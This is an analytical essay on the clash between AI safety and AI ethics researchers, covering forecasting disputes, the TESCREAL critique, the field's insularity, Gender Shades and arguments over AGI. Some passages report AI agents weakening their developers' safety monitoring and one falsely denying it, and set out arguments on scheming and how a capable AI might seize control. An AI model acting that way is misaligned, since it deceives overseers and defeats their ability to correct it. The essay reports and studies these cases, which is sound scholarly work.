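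The standard behind their argument is partly political. They accept that people can put probabilities on unique events, and they don't object to academic forecasting. They oppose a government limiting people's freedom because of a probability it can't justify to those people, and they place the burden of proof on whoever wants the limits. A forecast could be a sensible guess and still fail this test. They also do some boundary-work by claiming the field's name while disputing its members' right to it. They describe their own writing as evidence-based AI safety and advise readers not to give "any deference to the self-styled AI safety community".

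Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024 and narrowed 233 results to 81 papers on AI and existential risk. They found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". One paper, for example, defined intelligent machines as sentient ones, and another stipulated that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. But the databases leave out the forums and preprint servers where AI safety researchers publish much of their work, and Bareis and colleagues cite an earlier review that found the debate dominated by writing without peer review. Their result is therefore better evidence of what journals accept on the subject than of the work AI safety researchers rely on.

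Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, since others can record who is consistently right about AI progress, and that they complement tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept this for milestones, such as a model's score on a test, provided that the milestone is meaningful. Metaculus users gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Hickman's argument supports forecasts of milestones, but it supports forecasts of extinction only if skill at forecasting milestones carries over to extinction, which no record of past forecasts can establish.

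The host of the podcast Doom Debates was blunter, attributing the essay to "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology", the theory of how to revise degrees of belief as evidence comes in. This is also boundary-work, here directed at critics of AI safety. The objection fails because Narayanan and Kapoor had granted the Bayesian point and were arguing about public justification.

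A reader, Aryeh Englander, raised a better objection in the comments on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He asked whether uncertainty doesn't count against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was likely to increase existential risk, and had promised to argue for this later. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what would raise it. They wanted policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and Englander wanted policies that would also help if it were high. His objection doesn't weaken their criticism of the probabilities, but it does show that "don't restrict" doesn't follow from "we don't know".

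Lohn (2026) takes a position between the two sides in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn argues that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but that analysts can express uncertainty without asking for a single probability.

There has been more AI misbehaviour to observe since 2024. Fortune reported that by October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. That month OpenAI also described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

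These incidents show that AI systems can work against their developers' oversight in ordinary use, which was once mainly a hypothesis, but they don't establish the probability of extinction. Small asteroid impacts help scientists estimate the risk of large ones because the same physics governs both and scientists know roughly how frequency falls with size. Nobody knows how the frequency of minor AI incidents relates to the frequency of disasters. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal makes a similar point about deaths. Extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that estimate would describe present technology, not the future systems people worry about.

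In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment had been low that July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is correct, the danger is low for now, but the main reason for that will weaken as the models improve. Critics can therefore still fairly call any precise probability of extinction speculative, but no longer the claim that AI agents sometimes evade their developers' control.

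### Unscientific

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the goal of building AGI. Companies describe AGI as a scientific and engineering project, but Gebru and Torres maintain that it is neither. They make this argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, presents the paper on a page of the same name, and Jaiswal (2025) summarises the argument in detail in a work also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

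Gebru and Torres argue from ordinary engineering, where an engineer specifies what a product is for and the conditions in which it must work, then tests it against that specification. A system that is supposed to do everything has no such specification, so "one cannot design appropriate tests" to establish what people should and shouldn't use it for. They conclude that such a system is unsafe however carefully its makers proceed. They say the same of today's general-purpose models, which they see as products of the race towards AGI. They add that because these models are built on enormous datasets, developers are less likely to document or understand the data.

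Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue containing their paper, gives the example of a tool that only diagnoses disease. Its makers, she says, have a much better chance of understanding and controlling what it does. She calls this approach a return to traditional engineering practice. All three are applying an engineering standard, whether a system is clearly specified, rather than Popper's test of falsifiability. Safety engineers outside AI have raised some of the same concerns.

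Critics can also point to the conflicting definitions of AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has used the term for systems that outperform people at every economically valuable task. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a press report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined it as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) responds to a commentary in *Nature* which held that AGI had already arrived, because large language models show enough breadth and depth to meet the standard we apply to people. The term can therefore mean a distant goal, a financial target or something already on sale, and a prediction about AGI is hard to check until somebody says which they mean.

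Safety researchers have two replies. One is that much of their work doesn't depend on the concept of AGI. *Concrete Problems* describes a cleaning robot that disables its own vision, a fault that an engineer can reproduce and try to fix whatever AGI turns out to be. The other reply accepts the critics' premise that some systems may be impossible to test. In *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues argue that governance should "address the prospect of AI systems that cannot be safely tested". Like Gebru, they see this prospect as a reason for concern, and their remedies differ mainly in scope. Cohen and his colleagues would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods, while Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop pursuing general-purpose systems altogether.

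Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, also concedes that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a general-purpose system, because the range of possible inputs has no practical limit. Navaie compares this to medicine, where clinical trials can't cover every patient but have still made claims about treatments more reliable and easier to challenge. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks incomplete testing is worthless, but a weaker answer to Gebru and Torres, because a trial tests a drug for a stated condition in a stated group of patients, and they say AGI lacks that kind of specification.

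Their argument therefore damages the companies that build general systems much more than the people who study the dangers of those systems. A toxicologist can do sound work on a chemical that nobody should have made. But the companies that build these systems often study their dangers too, and Gebru and Torres accuse them of using the name "AI safety" to present themselves as humanity's protectors while they release unsafe products.

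A second, similar academic attack comes from outside AI ethics. In *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Milton Mueller treats AGI as an unscientific myth. In an earlier version, *The Myth of AGI*, he promised to expose three connected fallacies underlying "AGI doomer scenarios". Mueller directs the Internet Governance Project and works at Georgia Tech's school of public policy, so his expertise is in how governments and other bodies regulate digital networks. He and Gebru both reject AGI as a scientific idea, but he is mainly concerned that fear of it will lead to bad regulation, while she and Torres are mainly concerned with the harm done by companies that pursue it.

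### Ideological

Gebru and Torres also wanted to explain why anyone would pursue such an ill-defined goal. They attributed the pursuit to seven overlapping movements, which they call the TESCREAL bundle after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, for instance by giving them much longer lives or new senses. Rationalism here means the community on the online forum LessWrong, which is devoted to better reasoning, and effective altruists try to calculate how to do the most good. Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are related visions of a future transformed by technology.

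Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism about money and organisations, and histories of eugenics. They trace the bundle through transhumanism to early twentieth-century eugenicists. They also find that its movements share members, very rich supporters who have contributed tens of billions of dollars, a belief in both utopia and apocalypse, and discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ.

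Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains at most half of what the leading AI companies do. Google bought DeepMind in the hope of making money, but Torres says two of DeepMind's founders started it because they believed superintelligence would be the turning point of human history. Torres, who spent ten years in these circles and worked on AI safety, holds that the field "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement". In the same conversation, Jacob Metcalf, the special issue's other editor, called the movement's ideology "ungrounded in science".

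The norm at stake is Merton's norm of disinterestedness, which requires scientists not to let personal or group aims decide their results. But the history of eugenics doesn't refute any particular finding in AI safety, because the origin of a belief doesn't make it false. Johannes Kepler had mystical reasons for expecting order among the planets, and his laws of planetary motion are still right. Similarly, if an AI agent disables its monitoring, it has done so whether or not the person who noticed is a transhumanist.

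A second reply is that many people in AI safety don't hold these views. Gebru and Torres come close to accepting this when they write that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI" subscribes to them. Hinton and Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, had made their careers in mainstream machine learning. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether a label that covers so many beliefs is informative at all. It may still be useful for understanding the history of particular companies, as in Torres's account of DeepMind, but it is much less useful for predicting what a given safety researcher thinks. Ahmed, who studied the community, met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her they liked the people but not all of the ideas.

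Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the group AlgorithmWatch, criticise the reasoning rather than its origins. They say they take long-term risks seriously and that future people matter, but they object to multiplying a small probability of extinction by the value of all the people who might ever live. The product is so large that it outweighs any present concern, and a violation of somebody's rights counts for almost nothing. The calculation favours moral views that allow such sums over those that don't, though it appears neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad.

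This is a sound objection to the longtermist argument for AI safety, but the field doesn't need that argument. About eight billion people are alive today, so if the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament was right to put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, the expected loss is 240 million lives. The forecasting experts' median still gives about 30 million. Neither figure includes people in the far future. Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing from the opposite side, make the same point when they warn that even a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe affecting billions would seem to justify drastic policies. For someone who cares only about people alive today, the case for AI safety therefore depends almost entirely on whether these probabilities deserve any trust.

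Loi and colleagues make another argument that researchers could test. They describe a path to collapse in which human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity then can't deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as a takeover by misaligned AI, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They acknowledge that showing such a bias would require empirical research. A finding that AI safety funders ignore equally likely political dangers would be far better evidence of ideological influence than any account of the field's intellectual ancestry.

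### Insular

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. They began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the community large sums. Ahmed said in Overthink's *Episode 101* that they first looked at his FTX Future Fund. The fund closed when his company went bankrupt later that year, but the community kept growing. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), their paper on the community, appeared in the same issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's.

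An epistemic culture is the set of practices by which a group decides what it knows. Ahmed and her co-authors analysed four places where they could observe AI safety's:

- Web forums and career advice. Students read the same few books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, join campus groups and learn which jobs would do the most to reduce the risk.
- Forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the study to explain why forecasts became so important to a community that relies less than other scientists on peer review.
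- Research papers. Ahmed told Overthink that people post work on forums without peer review and build on each other's posts very quickly, because they consider the problem urgent.
- Prize competitions, which offer money for work on problems that matter to the community.

The study concludes that these practices reinforce each other and merge the members' moral convictions with their claims to knowledge. Because members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas also spread well beyond the forums. The standard applied here is again one of Merton's norms, outside scrutiny.

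Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe AI safety in depth and deliberately left out other communities, so their paper can't show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or any other young specialty with its own jargon and funders. They also don't test whether the AI safety community's claims are true, though they argue that anyone evaluating those claims should know how they arose.

Burrell told Hendrix that contributors to the special issue reviewed one another's papers, several of which had struggled to find a publisher. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had discouraged the contributors from writing about power or had found them too negative about computer scientists. AI safety researchers likewise say that academics dismissed their subject as fringe. After unsympathetic reviews, both groups turned to colleagues who understood what they were trying to do.

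AI safety researchers can less easily dismiss evidence from people close to their field. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* appeared in Transformer, a publication whose main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also a leading funder of AI safety. The essay describes researchers, donors and company staff who live near each other in London and the San Francisco Bay Area and are often friends or partners. Newcomers to the AI Alignment Forum, a selective discussion site, must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models ignore mainstream venues and so rediscover old methods.

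Transformer also reports that a group of researchers gave a warning about research on scheming, which is when an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers don't want. They compared this research to attempts some fifty years ago to teach language to apes, when scientists who hoped for a result read too much into the animals' behaviour. They noted that a small set of overlapping authors had written most of the papers that reported scheming. They wanted stricter methods because they took the danger seriously.

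AI safety researchers defend their publishing habits mainly by citing speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. Machine learning researchers of every kind post preprints for the same reason, and some overworked reviewers now have ChatGPT do their reviews. Speed is a fair reason to post preprints, but it doesn't explain why people should avoid outside criticism afterwards. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal who works on AI safety, asked colleagues outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. Their reasons included already working with everyone they wanted to talk to and not knowing how to write such papers.

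Some people in AI safety agree with the critics. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews from March 2023 to February 2024, asked people in the field about its biggest mistakes. Their answers included insularity, too much reliance on theoretical arguments, and the promotion of fringe views. The interviewees may not have been typical of the field, and some important organisations were missing.

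In a July 2026 paper, Navaie argues that AI safety needs stricter norms than the rest of AI research, because its researchers have to show that something disastrous will not happen, and an average score can hide the one failure that matters. As a remedy, Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification, with a scoring scheme that journals, funders and laboratories could apply. The proposal also includes graded levels of disclosure, so that researchers can let others check dangerous or commercially confidential work without publishing all of it.

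Navaie coded ten alignment papers to see how far current practice falls short. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and one met the standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny, Navaie was the only coder, and a larger study with two coders is under way. The measure is also harsh, because replications usually come after publication, when the original paper can no longer cite them. The pilot can't show that AI safety is worse than other areas of machine learning, because it has no comparable set of papers from them.

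Outside checks exist, but they often come from people with ties to those they check. Transformer notes that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the leading AI companies, and that it has hired from organisations connected with effective altruism. METR nevertheless criticised Anthropic's risk report severely, which is some evidence of independence. But part of its case rested on examples left out of the public version of the report, so a sceptic who distrusts everyone involved cannot check them.

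## Why do AI safety researchers say AI ethics is the wrong expertise?

AI safety researchers seldom attack AI ethics in their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed fewer than one in a hundred papers from the two fields as attempts to discredit the other side, and such attempts were more common in ethics papers. Complaints about AI ethics appear mostly in interviews, forum posts and comments, where readers can easily mistake one person's remark for the opinion of a whole field. Many of these complaints amount to the claim that ethics researchers have the wrong expertise because they know about present products rather than future ones, or about society rather than engineering.

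### Myopic

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could warn more freely that AI might outsmart people and take control. Interviewing him for CNN (2023), Jake Tapper said that Google had forced out Timnit Gebru for voicing concerns about AI, and asked whether Hinton wished he had stood behind the whistleblowers more. (Google maintains that Gebru resigned.) Hinton replied that they had "rather different concerns from mine" and that it was easier to speak out after leaving. He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of AI becoming smarter than people and taking control.

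Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, called this "stunning" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She said the harms that Hinton had ranked lower fall mainly on black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers, and she took his answer to mean "Those aren't existential to me." Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, made a similar complaint about his warnings in general. In *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), she listed discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography, and said Hinton was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off".

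Whittaker and Mitchell had both lost their jobs at Google after disputes with the company, though Google says Whittaker chose to leave. Both resented Hinton's silence at the time. Hinton later told Rolling Stone India, for *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and had not commented on her dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He still thought replacement by machines was the more serious threat to humanity, but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

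Part of the disagreement is over the word "existential". AI safety researchers use it for threats to humanity as a whole, and in that sense Hinton's ranking is close to true by definition, since a disaster that kills everyone is worse than one that harms some people. Whittaker used the word for threats to the lives of particular people. In February 2023, for example, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking after facial recognition software wrongly matched her face. They held her for 11 hours while she was eight months pregnant.

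A government deciding which experts to consult has to consider how severe each harm would be, how likely it is, and whether anyone knows how to prevent it. Police can stop arresting people on the strength of a facial match, but Hinton told Tapper it wasn't clear to him that anyone could solve the problem of controlling machines smarter than people. That uncertainty may be a reason to put more effort into the problem, as Hinton thought, but he didn't make that argument in his remark about Gebru.

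Hinton told Tapper that he was "not an expert on how to do regulation", but he thought the technology companies were most likely to see how to keep AI under control. Whittaker thought the main danger was that a few companies controlled the technology. This disagreement matters more for authority over AI than the remark about Gebru, because Hinton would seek help from the companies that Whittaker wants to restrain.

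Not everyone who shared Hinton's fears ranked the dangers as he did. In the same week, Yoshua Bengio, who had been warning about biased data and automated weapons for years, told O'Brien that the short-term and long-term dangers were both "very serious".

### Not technical

Other critics complain that AI ethics gives engineers nothing they can use, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. According to this argument, ethics researchers criticise whole social systems, so their recommendations are hard to formalise and build into a machine learning system. In Roytburg and Miller's summary, calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are morally important but "may lack the technical specificity required for direct intervention in model architecture or training". They report the argument without endorsing it, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count dismissing AI ethics as "non-technical" among the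 oversimplifications that hostile debate produces.

The publication record doesn't fit the label well. Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,959 papers purely about ethics and 2,874 purely about safety. Some of the ethics papers came from FAccT and AIES, which also publish law and social science. But those two conferences published only 1,775 papers of any kind between 2018 and July 2025, so roughly a thousand or more of the ethics papers must have passed review at conferences on machine learning, language processing or computer security.

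One of the field's best-known studies, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), is an example of such work. As a student, Joy Buolamwini noticed that face-detection software often missed her dark-skinned face. Years later, while working on another project, she found that the software detected her face when she put on a white Halloween mask. *Gender Shades* tested whether commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph had a similar fault.

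Buolamwini and Gebru first needed new photographs. In a benchmark the US government released in 2015, 79.6 per cent of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women, so a product could fail on most of those women and still score well. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries that had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker".

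In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the percentage of faces in each group that the software got wrong.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

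A vendor that published only the last column could have claimed accuracy of about 88 to 94 per cent. The other columns show that darker-skinned women were 21.3 per cent of the sample but accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the errors.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the quality of the portraits was comparable and a fifth of the members had lighter skin. The pattern remained, and every error Microsoft's product made there was on a darker woman. However, *Gender Shades* notes that skin colour may not be fully responsible, because it may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

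The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017, two months before publication, and all three released new versions of their products within about seven months of the paper's arrival. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, the error rate for darker women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon's product, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker women. The comparison suggests naming the companies made a difference, but Amazon's product might also have been improving, since nobody had measured it in 2017.

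The scoping argument fails for this study. Buolamwini and Gebru gave engineers a dataset, a measurement and a target, and the engineers used them. But gender classification is unusually easy to test, because the researchers could label each portrait and count the errors. Nobody has a comparable way to score whether a city's use of a system is just.

The companies' later decisions also show that advice can be useful without being about model design, since a company can follow advice not to sell a product. To get better training data, IBM had collected photographs from Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset. In June 2020, during protests over racial equality, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to the police, at least for a time. In 2022, Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards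 for facial recognition* announced that the company would retire features that claimed to infer emotions, gender or age from a face. Fortune (2022) reported that Microsoft kept the features for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, which describes the world to people with visual impairments.

### Political

AI safety researchers have also tried to separate their subject from arguments about what chatbots should be allowed to say. *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (Christiano, 2022), published soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, described alignment as the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designers want. Christiano cared about this problem mainly because he put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at 10 to 20 per cent. Companies were using alignment techniques to make chatbots "extremely conservative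 and inoffensive", and he worried that people who disliked those chatbots would turn against alignment itself.

Christiano's solution was to separate the technique from its uses. If researchers solved alignment, developers could decide whether their systems produced sexual content or commented on politics, customers could choose between systems, and legislators could set limits. He had personal opinions about these decisions, but as an alignment researcher he did not consider himself "in the business of pushing for or against" them. His one exception was that developers should not build or deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone.

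Comments under his post already showed the backlash he feared. One reader complained that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics" and asked whether anyone still cared about extinction. Some people in AI safety wanted a name that nobody could stretch in this way, and Yudkowsky and others began to write about "AI notkilleveryoneism". A company can call a swear-word filter a safety feature, but it couldn't plausibly apply this deliberately clumsy term to one.

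This is boundary-work to protect autonomy, the last of Gieryn's three occasions. Christiano assigned responsibility for unpopular uses to companies and legislators, much as the National Academy's panel in 1982 had distinguished university research from the technology that others developed from it. In Abbott's terms, he gave up any claim to jurisdiction over what chatbots say to secure jurisdiction over the technical problem. He was more candid than the panel, because he stated his one political demand in the same post. He didn't mention AI ethics, but the decisions he set aside include many that ethics researchers study, so his definition places much of their expertise outside alignment.

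Ethics researchers reply that somebody has to choose what a system is aligned to, and that this choice is political. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers ask how to hold a system to its objective, while ethics researchers ask whose values and interests the objective represents. Even aligning a system to what its designer wants answers the ethics researchers' question, because it puts the designer first.

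Johnson's (2026) University of Sydney doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, extends this argument to the tests researchers use. When OpenAI introduced an early model trained on human preferences, it reported a single "win rate", which merged the judgements of people who may have disagreed. Johnson instead compared a model's answers with those of World Values Survey respondents in many countries. On whether they would object to homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands. Engineers can measure that distance, but measurement cannot establish which country the model should resemble. Johnson also found that a Google model gave divergent answers about family depending on whether the question used "not important" or "unimportant".

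Christiano could accept all of this and still defend his distinction, because a technique for making systems follow instructions is separate from the instructions themselves. The harder objection came from readers on his own side, who pointed out that controllable AI might give a few companies or governments unprecedented power. He answered that he could not imagine a technique that would serve humanity's overall values but not a smaller group's. He therefore thought that people who feared AI would strengthen their opponents should resist AI development itself rather than hope that nobody could control it. This answer is reasonable for someone who expects uncontrolled AI to be catastrophic, but to someone who thinks that unlikely, alignment researchers are still improving a tool while declining to judge its owners.

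Some safety researchers also disliked the idea of a boundary. Stephen Casper agreed that a backlash was possible but rejected the general view that work on existential safety is separate from work on near-term problems. Another reader had taken Christiano's title to mean that the work was separate, and wished the two communities would collaborate more.

### Wrong about language models

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh record another label for ethics researchers, "AI capability deniers", which they also consider an oversimplification. The charge is that people who misjudged what language models could do should not advise governments on what these models will do next.

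Some prominent critics did make strong statements about the limits of AI. In June 2022, Gebru and Mitchell denied that AI had the "reasoning and comprehension abilities" they said companies were promoting, according to AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence* (2022). In a session of *The Futurist Summit* with Whittaker and the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, a speaker said generative AI produced plausible text with "no relationship to facts" and concluded, "It's not useful in most serious contexts." Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team, told Rolling Stone India that she and her colleagues called language models "Spicy autocorrect".

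These were descriptions of the models of the time more than forecasts, and some may have been fair in 2022. But anyone who used them to predict the next four years would have been badly wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem that had been beyond every AI, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

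AI systems have also answered questions that no human had answered. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. In November Scott Aaronson, whose lecture four years earlier had described the hostility between the two fields, announced the proof of a quantum computing conjecture that bears his name. According to The Quantum Insider, a start-up's research system running an unreleased Anthropic model had found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks each logical step, has verified the proof, and human experts have worked through it and understood it.

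It is hard to see what "reasoning" could mean if finding such a proof doesn't require it. "Comprehension" is less clear, because someone who thinks that understanding needs conscious experience, or contact with the world that words describe, can hold that a machine proves theorems without understanding them. But this is a claim about the nature of minds, and it no longer helps a legislator predict what the machines will be able to do. The summit remark about usefulness is plainly out of date, although models still fall short at some professional work. In November 2026, Epoch reported that it had tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and that none had met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them.

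The critics' claims about harm should be judged separately. In their 2022 article, Gebru and Mitchell also warned that companies were racing to deploy ever larger models without sufficient safeguards, regulation or understanding of how they worked. That warning has held up well, and many AI safety researchers now say much the same. A proof in quantum computing also has no bearing on whether companies took writers' work without permission or, as Rolling Stone India reports, paid content moderators in Kenya as little as $1.32 an hour for work that left them traumatised.

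Other claims about harm do depend on what systems can do, and progress may weaken or strengthen them. More accurate facial recognition should lead to fewer arrests like Woodruff's, but it also makes it easier for a government to track its opponents. A critic who expected systems to stay unreliable would have anticipated the mistaken arrests but underestimated the surveillance.

People outside AI ethics also had doubts about language models. Aidan Gomez co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models and went on to run an AI company. In 2023 he told O'Brien that fears of extinction were "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. No source here shows that ethics researchers as a group made worse predictions than other computer scientists. The charge is fair against certain statements by particular people, and it is a good reason to discount their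 technical forecasts, but not their evidence about harm.

### Unwilling to discuss extinction

People who fear extinction from AI also complain that ethics researchers attack their motives and ignore their argument. Hinton gave a short version of that argument on CNN. He said that a system much more intelligent than people would have learned from them how to manipulate, and that it could find ways around restrictions because it would know how to program. He added that there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

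In a reply to a reader of his post, Christiano added a reason why a system might seek control. He thought a takeover most plausible once people let a system act on its own by sending its outputs to a computer as commands, and trained it to choose whatever achieves a desired outcome. If developers have little say over which outcome the system pursues, it may tend to seize control, because control is useful for almost any goal. He judged that GPT-4 was not capable enough to do this. If a model might be capable enough, he would ask its developers for evidence that it wouldn't try.

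Whittaker partly answered this argument in an interview with Fast Company. Asked whether people shouldn't worry, then, that AI would come to life and wipe out humanity, she said there was no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness". That is beside the point, because neither Hinton's version nor Christiano's requires a conscious machine. But she also said that "We can still unplug the servers", and that data centres could flood or run out of cooling water. This is a real objection, because it denies that a clever program could keep control of the physical world. Hinton gave a reply to it at a conference the same week, saying that machines that can't pull levers "can certainly get us to pull levers". The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring in 2026 suggest a further difficulty, because people have to notice a problem before they can shut a system down.

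Chowdhury's comments in Rolling Stone India fit the charge much better. She said that people who worry about extinction tend to be wealthy, white and male, and added that those who rarely suffer from inequality think the world's biggest problem is whether AI could "set off a nuclear weapon". This might explain why some people find the danger vivid, but it gives no reason to think the danger isn't real. Gebru came closer to mockery in *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, where she described AGI as a God if its makers build it right and the devil if they build it wrong.

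Reactions to the one-sentence statement on extinction of May 2023 are harder to judge. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Emily Bender tweeted about what happens when "the AI bros scream", as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Neither remark addresses the argument for extinction risk, but the statement contained no argument either. It relied on the authority of its signatories, including the heads of three AI companies, and when people offer their authority as evidence, it is reasonable to ask what they stand to gain. The company heads in particular needed to answer Goudarzi's question of why they kept releasing and improving the technology if it frightened them so much.

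The charge doesn't hold for all of AI ethics. Gebru and Torres's argument against untestable general-purpose systems is about whether anyone can make them safe, not the motives of the people who fear them.

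## Who else claims expertise in making AI safe?

Gebru and Torres appealed to ordinary engineering practice when they argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. Some engineers make a similar case for their own expertise. Designers of aircraft, nuclear plants and other hazardous technology worked on safety for decades before anyone applied the word to AI, and some specialists in their methods now say that AI safety researchers have adopted the word but not the methods. Computer security researchers, philosophers and AI companies each define "safety" in their own way, and the choice of definition affects who counts as an expert.

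### Safety as a property of whole systems

System safety engineering is the discipline of finding hazards and removing or controlling them. A hazard is a state of a system that could lead to harm, whether or not any part has failed. Two aircraft flying too close together are in a hazardous state even if both are working perfectly. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the discipline, says it covers management, operators' psychology, licensing and the law as well as machinery.

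*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) used Leveson's work to criticise the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published the week before. Yoshua Bengio chaired that report, and 96 experts contributed to it. The report defined the safety of an AI system mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. It described a system as one or more models combined with components such as content filters and a user interface, and left out the people who use the system.

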